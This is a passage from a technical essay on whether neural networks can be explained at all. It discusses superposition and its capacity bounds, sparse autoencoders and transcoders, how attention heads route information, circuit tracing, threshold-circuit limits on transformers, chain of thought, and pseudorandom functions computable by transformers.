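A later layer can clean this up by subtracting 0.31 from each reading and then applying a ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. If only feature 1 is active, only feature 1 gets through, although its value shrinks from 1 to 0.69. When features 1 and 2 are active, both get through with the correct value of 1. But when features 1 and 3 are active, only feature 2 gets through, even though it is absent. No decoder could fix this if feature 2 can take the value 0.62, because $w_1 + w_3$ is the same vector as $0.62\,w_2$.

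Superposition helps when such collisions are rare. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more of the five are active on 0.1% of inputs. A layer that stored two features at right angles and dropped the other three would lose an active feature on 3% of inputs. Shi and colleagues analyze a smaller case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Sharing gives a smaller error than dropping one feature whenever each is active less than half the time.

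Small trained networks behave this way. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks with five features and two dimensions kept two features at right angles when features were often active. When features were active less often, the networks switched to pairs pointing in opposite directions, and then to the pentagon. But the shape depends on the training objective. *Alternative models of superposition* reports that networks fit dozens of features into two dimensions when the loss counts only errors on active features.

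### How many directions fit

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions have a cosine larger than $c$ in size with probability at most $2e^{-c^2 d/2}$. It follows that at least

$$e^{c^2 d/4}$$

directions fit with no pair exceeding $c$. With 4,096 dimensions, that guarantees 28,000 directions if every pair must be within about 6° of a right angle ($c = 0.1$), and $6 \times 10^{17}$ if 12° is acceptable ($c = 0.2$).

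Reading features is harder than storing them. If 50 features are active and each overlaps with the one you want by 0.1, the interference could add up to 5, which would hide a feature whose value is 1. Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions needed for a single linear readout to work on every combination of $k$ active features grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced the activation needs only about $k$ times a logarithm. So a linear probe can miss a feature that a better decoder would find.

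### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as "in French and about food". The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features uses one neuron per pair, or about $m^2/2$ neurons. Hänni and colleagues found a way that uses fewer. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires if at least two features in that subset are active. To find out whether features 1 and 2 are both active, you average the activations of the neurons connected to both. Other active features can also make these neurons fire, but this affects only a small share of them if few features are active at once.

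They prove three upper bounds for inputs with at most $s$ active features, allowing a readout error of at most $\varepsilon$. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and powers of $\log m$.

- If each feature has its own input, $\tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon^2)$ neurons are enough to compute every pairwise AND, for fixed $s$.
- If the inputs are themselves in superposition, $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2)$ neurons are enough, again for fixed $s$.
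- A network of width $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3}s^2)$ and depth $2L$ can emulate any Boolean circuit of width $m$ and depth $L$, if $L$ is at most polynomial in $m$. It works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most $s$ features active at every step.

The omitted logarithmic factors can be huge. The first bound contains $\log^8 m$, which Shi and colleagues estimate is about 25 billion for a million features.

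Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound. Their task is to compute an ordered list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs. Any architecture that can compute every such list, with different parameters for each, needs $\Omega(m' \log m')$ bits of parameters (at least a constant times $m' \log m'$). This is true even if it may be wrong on some fixed fraction, below half, of a specified set of inputs. For a network with a constant number of $n \times n$ layers and a constant number of bits per parameter, it follows that

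$$n = \Omega\!\left(\sqrt{m' \log m'}\right).$$

So $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ features in this sense, but can store exponentially many. The bound is nearly tight, because Adler and Shavit also construct a network with $O(\sqrt{m'}\,\log m')$ neurons and $O(m' \log^2 m')$ parameters that makes no errors when at most two inputs are active. The all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than the lower bound because it computes one fixed set of ANDs, and the bound applies only to architectures that can compute any list.

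We can explain a network that computes 10,000 ANDs, each of two features out of 1,000, by listing the ANDs. There are about 500,000 possible pairs, so naming one takes 19 bits and the whole list takes 190,000. By the counting argument, almost every such list needs about that many bits, whether it is encoded in weights or in an exact explanation. But anyone can understand each line of the list. Adler and Shavit's bound doesn't assume superposition, so a network with a separate neuron for every AND would need the same list, though the list would be easier to find.

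Researchers may also be able to read more features from a network than it uses. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. A causal explanation needs to include only the features that affect later steps.

### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

These networks are hand-designed, and it has been surprisingly hard to produce one by training. A toy model from 2025 seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to a design accident that mixed the inputs into the target answers. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

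Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the source of the mixing and changed the loss. Under the usual squared error, their network computed half of the 100 functions perfectly and the rest not at all. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect. Language models are trained with a different loss on a very different task, so this result doesn't settle which kind of solution they learn.

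Training doesn't always find the solutions that theorists design. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs task. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* reports that a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names used the handcrafted mechanism only in part.

### Directions instead of neurons

Superposition does rule out explanations in which each variable is a single neuron. In the pentagon, the first neuron is positive for features 1, 2 and 5 and negative for features 3 and 4, so swapping its value between two inputs disturbs all five readings. A theorem whose $M$ contains only single neurons could easily be true of real transformers. (A neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition, though. Rotating two features by 45° in a two-neuron layer mixes both neurons, while the features stay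 at right angles.)

Directions avoid this problem. To switch feature 1 on, you add $w_1$ to the activation, which leaves the values $f_2$ to $f_5$ unchanged. However, the pentagon doesn't fit the definition of causal abstraction that worked for the network with neurons $p$ and $q$. That definition gives each variable its own coordinates, and the plane has only two, however it is rotated. $M$ therefore has to allow overlapping directions and a decoder that relies on sparsity. Otherwise the pentagon network would count as inexplicable under the theorem merely because it has more variables than neurons. $D$ also has to be chosen carefully, because switching on feature 3 while feature 1 is active produces a state that decodes as feature 2.

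Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network shows how short an explanation in these terms can be. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, called a codeword, and the output weights roughly undo the encoding. Given the codewords, three numbers (the input weight for neurons in the codeword, the weight for all others, and a scale for the output) define a network whose loss is 1.13 times the original's, compared with 28 times for a network that ignores half the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the account causally by moving one feature's activation values onto another feature's codeword. The strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tried.

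The codewords take about 2,300 bits to write down, less than 1% of what the network's 10,000 weights take at 32 bits each. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can't fully explain why the individual weights vary as they do, so an impossibility theorem that required an exact match might still hold. But this network appears to compute in superposition, and it still has a short causal explanation at a moderate tolerance.

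Superposition is therefore not enough to prove impossibility. A sceptic would have to show that no change of coordinates, including those with more directions than dimensions, gives a small causal model within the tolerance. The bounds on neurons don't show this, because they limit what a network can compute, not how it can be described.

I think the sheer number of features gives the sceptic a better argument than their overlap does.

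Anthropic's researchers extracted as many as 33.5 million feature directions from Claude 3 Sonnet in a single dictionary, and they thought it quite likely that the full set was orders of magnitude larger. At roughly 480 bits per ten-word label, reading 33.5 million labels would take four years without sleep. Reading a hundred times as many would take 400 years, which exceeds any value of $k$ based on a lifetime's reading. But the argument assumes that nobody can organise the features into a shorter description, and it covers only explanations of the whole model. It would also apply to a network with a separate neuron for every feature.

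### What sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave out

Researchers find most of these directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them, plus a remainder. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. The entries of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Shi and colleagues collect several measurements of what these methods miss:

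| Model and method | Measure | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, sparse autoencoders | Variance of activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sparse autoencoders of unlimited size (extrapolated) | Variance of activations | About 19% |
| 18-layer model, one transcoder per layer | Weighted paths from input to output | 63% |
| The same model, cross-layer transcoder | Weighted paths from input to output | 39% |

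A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a component had only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. An unexplained 35% could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all.

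The choice between dictionary entries and neurons sometimes clearly matters. About 100 dictionary entries accounted for most of a small Pythia model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But deleting the parts of the residual stream that the dictionary did not reconstruct severely disrupted the model, so the small circuit depended on unexplained activity.

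A dictionary can also score well while missing many of the features it is meant to find. In a test on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, two common kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. Another kind recovered 99.9% in a related test from the same study, so the directions were recoverable. In a similar result for a transformer trained on chess games, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 at identifying properties of the board, while linear probes, which researchers train on the right answers, scored 0.98.

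These failures are mostly evidence about the tools. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes part of the gap to the sparse autoencoder's fixed encoder, which must estimate every feature in a single pass. Solving the sparse-recovery problem separately for each input can do better.

The tools can make an explanation too long as well as incomplete. On artificial data with only two underlying features, a dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better on the usual training objective than the best one with two. A newer method that splits up the weights instead of the activations seems less prone to this. On a language model with 67 million parameters, it used 6,500 to 7,000 components whether the researchers allowed half their usual number or four times as many. But the researchers could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

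Knowing the right directions doesn't immediately reveal how the features are connected either, because an estimate of the connection between two features includes contributions from every feature that overlaps with them. For one feature in a one-layer language model, the real and spurious connections were of similar size, so no cut-off could separate them. To build a theorem on this, a sceptic would have to prove that no other method can separate the real connections from the spurious ones, and that the spurious ones affect the output too much to ignore.

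### Superposition outside transformers

Most of the theory of superposition comes from small MLPs, and none of the bounds above uses attention. Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to any model with adjustable parameters, even one that isn't a neural network.

Other architectures also share dimensions between features. Shi and colleagues describe recurrent networks that have to repeat their inputs after a delay, using a two-dimensional memory. The networks kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays, because they had to store each feature once for every step it waited. Work from 2018 on word vectors found that the vector for an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings.

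The architecture may still affect how much superposition occurs. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts less of it in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each input. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

The residual stream adds a complication because a transformer could use it to build up one feature over several layers. Some experiments with dictionaries that span layers are consistent with this but don't establish it, and Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for that case. Attention is a bigger gap. Researchers who trace a model's computation with transcoders hold its attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why a head moves information from one token rather than another.

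## Attention that depends on the input

Tracing methods that hold attention patterns fixed leave out the part of a transformer that a sceptic may find most suspicious. The connections between an MLP's neurons have the same strength on every input, but attention heads determine for each prompt which tokens exchange information, so the network's effective wiring changes with the text. A circuit that is right for one prompt may be wrong for the next, and there are astronomically many possible wirings, so the sceptic concludes that no fixed circuit can explain the model.

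This is correct if a circuit is a diagram of which token positions send information to which others. But an explanation can also include the rule that selects those connections, and that rule may be short.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. A head at position $i$ gives each position up to $i$ a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted sum to the stream:

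$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 become weights of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so a modest lead in the scores is enough for one position to get nearly all the attention.

The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs the QK and OV circuits. If the attention weights $a_{ij}$ were the same for every input, the head would only apply a fixed linear operation, so the QK circuit is the only part that makes this operation depend on the input.

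### Counting the routes

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads. If each of these 144 heads puts nearly all its attention on one of 1,000 positions, there are $1000^{144} = 10^{432}$ possible patterns at the last position alone. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, study a simplified transformer in which each head attends only to its highest-scoring position. They prove that the maximum number of regions into which such a network divides its input space grows as

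$$N^{\min(H,\,D-1)\,L}$$

for $N$ positions, $H$ heads per layer, $L$ layers and a residual stream with $D$ dimensions. For GPT-2 the exponent is again 144.

A plain MLP with no attention can have far more patterns than GPT-2's heads. For example, 4,096 neurons that are each either on or off have $2^{4096}$ combinations, or about $10^{1233}$.

Many of these combinations never occur. Three neurons that read two inputs divide the plane with three lines, which make at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight on–off combinations is impossible. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also cites a result that a one-dimensional path through the input space crosses only about as many regions as there are neurons, up to a constant factor. A billion prompts can't produce more than a billion patterns at their last tokens.

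The number of possible attention patterns is a poor guide to how long an explanation must be. A ten-line sorting program can rearrange 1,000 names in about $10^{2567}$ ways. GPT-2's weights generate all its attention patterns, and at 16 bits each they take up about 2 billion bits, which a person could read in six months of continuous reading. Listing the patterns would take vastly longer, but an explanation doesn't need to list them.

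### Variables whose value is a position

Suppose a network outputs the largest number in a list. One causal model of it is

$$P = \text{the position of the largest number}, \qquad Y = x_P.$$

This covers every route in one line, for lists of any length. The select operation in RASP expresses the same idea. The causal graph is also fixed, with an arrow from every number to $Y$, and $P$ determines which arrow matters on a particular input.

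An interchange intervention can test whether the network really uses such a variable:

| | List | $P$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 8, 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Source | 9, 1, 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Base with the source's $P$ | 3, 8, 5 | 1 | 3 |

The predicted answer, 3, is not the answer to either original list. A network that stored the largest number instead of its position would output 9 after the swap.

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, are the best-known example in language models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found looser versions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a rhyming text, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because it was matching the "ee" sound instead of the word. It copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so all the extra complexity was in where the head attended.

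Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more elaborate mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model marks each drink by its order in the story. At the end of the question it builds a matching mark, which works like a pointer. Attention finds the drink with the same mark and copies its name.

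They tested this by swapping in the final token's activations from a second story, in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. If the activations contain a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. It did so consistently for swaps anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by then.

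Position alone works less well for longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models up to 20 groups such as "Ann loves ale". In the middle of the list, a pointer to the group's position accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's answers, which probably helps explain why Li and colleagues' position hypothesis did so poorly on the same model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two more pointers. To separate the three, they used pairs of prompts like these:

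- Base: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Source: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

After a swap, the model would answer "jam" if the pointer were to the second group, "ale" if it were to the group containing Ann, and "pie" if it were directly to the word "pie".

With 20 groups, the three pointers have 8,000 combinations of values. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula with 44 adjustable numbers that adds up the three influences. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all the groups as equally likely. The model's probabilities were averaged over 150 swaps for each combination, so the formula may do worse on a single prompt. The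 same mixture of pointers appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Explaining the behaviour on longer lists therefore took a few dozen more numbers, rather than a separate circuit for each route.

### Attention patterns that reveal little

Reading attention patterns is a poor way to find such rules. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) show why in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a network that has to predict which brackets may come next in a language of nested brackets. The network doesn't have to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, although you would expect it to and Friedman and colleagues' networks seem to.

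Deleting a matched pair never changes what may come next. "([]" allows the same continuations as "(". So a network can work by making matched pairs cancel:

$$a_{\text{open}}\, v_{\text{open}} + a_{\text{close}}\, v_{\text{close}} = 0,$$

where $a$ is the attention that each bracket of the pair receives and $v$ is what the head copies from it. Wen and colleagues derive a balance condition of this kind for two-layer transformers. It constrains attention very little. The second layer can attend equally to everything, provided that a closing bracket's value is the negative of its partner's. Only the unmatched opening brackets are then left in the average, and an MLP can read off the deepest one. Or the layer can attend ten times as strongly to one kind of pair, which still cancels.

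Training also produces this variety. The trained networks were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns still differed from one network to another. The average difference was 2.20 to 2.27, on a measure where random patterns would have scored 2.85.

This supports an impossibility claim about explanations that consist only of attention patterns. Someone who sees only uniform attention can't tell whether the network is matching brackets or computing nothing useful. But the network with uniform attention has a short causal explanation, which is that matched pairs cancel. Finding it requires examining what the head copies as well as where it attends. Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict work on whole circuits.

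### Explaining why a head looks where it does

Lindsey and colleagues traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku with the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which freezes attention patterns to make the interactions between features linear and therefore much easier to calculate. Because the patterns are frozen, the resulting explanation can leave out why the model attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the trace shows only that this prediction came from the earlier word "Sally".

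Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill some of this gap. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, and each of these is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$s \approx \sum_{f,g} \alpha_f\,\beta_g\,(W_Q v_f)\cdot(W_K v_g).$$

Here $\alpha_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ at the attending position, $\beta_g$ is the strength of feature $g$ at the position it attends to, and $v_f$ and $v_g$ are the features' directions. (I have left out the scaling factor and the bias terms.) In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match made the model predict generic aunts' names instead.

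In one example, a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether bananas are yellow. Earlier traces showed similar inputs from the word "banana" whether the question said "yellow" or "red", so they couldn't explain why the answers differed. The information came through different heads, some of which attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model apparently doesn't compute a banana's colour as a separate step.

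Positions compete for attention, so a full explanation has to include why a head did not attend to the alternatives. With this method, Kamath and colleagues can find those reasons only by manual inspection. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't trace how the model identifies the correct answer. Other work, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), still freezes attention.

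Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model uses a fixed circuit for a task. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task of naming who receives an object, as in the sentences about Mary and John, and varied the order of the names and the wording. The circuits differed from prompt to prompt but fell into groups. GPT-2 small had two groups, one for each order of the names. Pythia-160M had more groups, which differed by wording.

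In GPT-2, a head that copies the answer uses different information in the two groups. If the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark to find the name. If the recipient comes first, the copying head uses more general cues about sentence structure. So one circuit isn't enough to explain GPT-2's behavior on this task, but two circuits and a rule for choosing between them might be enough.

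The individual signals are harder to explain. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each one, and counted the signal as interpretable if a language-model judge matched the description to relevant text significantly more often than to random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model did worst, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

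Another approach is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains existing models to use fewer attention connections. It reports that accounting for 90% of the attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads.

An explanation can be correct for many prompts and still miss the general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that has at least three unrelated jobs, one of which involves years. The tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. Every example they examined suggested that it did this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The corrected rule, however, is no longer than the original.

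### Other networks that route by input

Transformers are not the only networks whose wiring depends on the input. A mixture-of-experts layer, which many large transformers use in place of an MLP, contains $N$ small networks called experts. A router gives each expert a score, $W_r x + b_r$, and runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. With 64 experts and 8 active at a time, each layer has

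$$\binom{64}{8} \approx 4.4 \text{ billion}$$

possible selections, and 45 such layers have about $10^{434}$, close to the figure for GPT-2's heads. As Su and colleagues note, researchers used mixtures of experts in recurrent networks before they added them to transformers.

Gated recurrent networks also route information by input, without attention or experts. An LSTM, a design from the 1990s, updates each entry of its memory by

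$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t,$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ is new information and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input and previous state. If $f_t$ is near 1, the old value survives, and if it is near 0, the network erases it. With 1,000 entries and 1,000 steps, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns of keeping and erasing.

An LSTM can use an earlier word only if it has kept the information in memory, whereas an attention head can retrieve information from any earlier position. This difference matters for explanations because it makes variables whose values are positions well suited to transformers. To get an impossibility theorem from attention, a sceptic would have to prove that the rules for choosing positions have no short description, and counting the possible routes would not help prove this.

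## Circuit-complexity classes and undecidable questions

Counting attention patterns doesn't help the sceptic. Theorists have also proved limits on which problems a transformer can solve, but most of these weaken the sceptic's case, because a network that can't compute anything very complicated should be easier to explain.

### Threshold circuits

A Boolean circuit is a diagram of gates that each output 0 or 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a number of levels that stays the same however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.)

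For example, a TC0 circuit can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. One level of gates checks whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. The next levels use those answers to check whether the number of 1s is exactly one, three, five or any other odd number, and output 1 if it is. A million-bit string needs far more gates than a ten-bit string, but no more levels. Circuits without majority gates form the smaller class AC0, which can't do this.

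Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it has logarithmic precision. This means that, on an input of $n$ tokens, the activations at each position take up at most $c \log n$ bits for some constant $c$. That is enough to store a few positions in the text, but not the whole text. The proof turns the transformer into a circuit:

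1. A function of $c \log n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit with three levels can look up its value in a table. This handles every operation on one or two positions, such as an attention score or an MLP.
2. Only an attention head's weighted sum involves all $n$ positions, and threshold circuits can add $n$ short numbers in a fixed number of levels.
3. Each layer therefore adds a fixed number of levels, and the number of layers doesn't depend on $n$.

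A single algorithm must also generate the circuits for all input lengths, a condition called uniformity. Without it, the circuit for length $n$ could have the answer to whether the $n$th computer program ever halts built into it, and no program can work out all those answers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that one program with very little memory can write out the right circuit for any length, so the infinitely many circuits share one finite description.

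TC0 probably excludes some simple tasks, such as tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles. This isn't certain because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They also report that transformers with fixed precision can solve only problems in AC0. Limits on AC0 don't depend on unproved assumptions, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis didn't affect them. One such limit, from *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), implies that these transformers can't detect cliques whose size grows with the graph.

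Like the hardness results for finding circuits, these limits apply only as input length grows without bound, so strictly they imply nothing about a model with a fixed context window.

### Writing out the steps

A model can get around the TC0 limit with a chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass through the network. To track the cups, it can write down the new order after every shuffle, so no single step is hard.

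*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps. The first and last rows below come from newer results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

| Steps written for an input of $n$ tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $n$ | Anything a program can solve by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
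| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

The results in the second and third rows assume idealised attention and a slightly modified layer normalisation. The networks in these proofs are hand-built, but training can find some of them. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a one-layer transformer can learn a version of the shuffling task by gradient descent.

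This extra power doesn't require a longer explanation, because the weights are the same at every step. An explanation of one step, followed by "repeat", covers the whole run. Predicting where a long run will end may still be hard, as it was for the five-state Turing machine with ten rules.

### Seven theories and what training finds

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories, including AC0 and TC0, with the performance of small trained transformers and large language models. No theory fitted all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy.

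TC0 predicts that detecting an odd number of 1s is easy, but the small transformers couldn't fit even their training data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a failure of training, since a transformer that solves the task exists. Transformers also learned tasks that theories predicted would be hard. AC0 predicts that deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is hard, because the theory assumes that a head attends to only one position, but trained transformers learned to do it. Another theory is based on C-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose programs work by counting earlier tokens. The theory has no attention that depends on content, so it predicts that following a chain of lookups through a text is hard. Small transformers learned this too, and could do it on longer texts than they had trained on.

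A proof that some transformer in TC0 computes a strange function supports only the "some transformer" version of the template, unless training tends to produce such functions.

### A shallow circuit can still be huge

The TC0 theorem removes one possible reason for thinking transformers inexplicable, which is that a single pass might contain an endlessly growing chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using threshold circuits to describe the mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* cites another of their results, that a kind of logic can also express everything a log-precision transformer computes. Sentences in this logic can include phrases like "at more than half of the positions".

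But the restatement may not be short, because the theorem limits depth, while the sceptic's bound $k$ is on length. Suppose each position has 4,096 activations of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits, and the input has 1,024 tokens. Then $\log_2 n$ is 10, $c$ is about 6,554, and a table of the kind used in the proof has $2^{65{,}536}$ rows for a single position. A circuit that did the network's arithmetic directly would be much smaller, but it would still have to contain the weights. TC0 also contains every table of facts of polynomial size, including random ones.

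### Functions that look random

A shallow computation can also be impossible to recognise from outside. A pseudorandom function is one that anyone with its secret key can compute easily, but that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from a table of random answers, even by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. In 1997 the cryptographers Moni Naor and Omer Reingold described one that TC0 circuits can compute. Its key includes a prime $p$, a base $g$ and a list of numbers $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_n$, and its value on a string of bits $x$ is

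$$f(x) = g^{\,a_0 \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} a_i} \bmod p.$$

You multiply $a_0$ by the key numbers that the 1s in the input pick out, raise $g$ to the product, and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$. In an example with $p = 23$ and $g = 2$, the key numbers are 3, 5, 9 and 2. Only the exponent's remainder modulo 11 matters, because $2^{11}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

| Input | Product of key numbers | Remainder modulo 11 | Output |
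|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 | 16 |
| 101 | 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 | 8 | 3 |
| 110 | 3 × 5 × 9 = 135 | 3 | 8 |
| 111 | 3 × 5 × 9 × 2 = 270 | 6 | 18 |

Real keys use numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long. The function is then pseudorandom if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. This assumption is roughly that certain powers of $g$ look random to anyone who doesn't know the exponents.

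Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers capture all of TC0 if their vectors can grow with the input length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with idealised attention capture exactly uniform TC0 if the input includes enough blank tokens. So some transformers compute pseudorandom functions, and no efficient method that uses only their inputs and outputs can explain them, even with a generous error tolerance. If the outputs are converted to random-looking bits, no such method can predict a new bit noticeably better than chance.

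These transformers still have short explanations, and the result limits only whether someone can find them. For 128-bit inputs, 256-bit key numbers and a 2,048-bit prime, the whole key takes about 37,000 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes, and the rule fits in a sentence. The explanation is also causal. It correctly predicts that changing the remainder in the last row from 6 to 8 will change the output from 18 to 3.

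Even as a limit on what people can find, the assumption covers only those who can't read the weights, and interpretability researchers can. If the weights contain the key in a recognisable form, researchers can find it. A sceptic would also need to assume that someone can scramble the weights so thoroughly that the key stays hidden even from people who can read them.

Ordinary training is also very unlikely to produce a given pseudorandom function. If gradient descent could learn one from examples and predict new outputs, training would be an efficient way to distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, and by definition no efficient way exists. The worry is more realistic for a network that someone has deliberately tampered with.

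Multiplication shows the same gap between looking random and having no short description, without any unproved assumption. Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, consider transformers whose heads each retrieve only a fixed number of positions. Such a transformer sees two random numbers and all the correct digits of their product so far, and has to predict the next digit. Away from the two ends of the product, its advantage over guessing is exponentially small. For a one-layer network predicting the middle binary digit of the product of two 1,000-bit numbers, with eight retrieved positions in all, the advantage is less than $3.01 \times 10^{-15}$. Yet children learn a complete description of multiplication at school. (The theorem doesn't cover ordinary attention, which can average over the whole text.)

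### The cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

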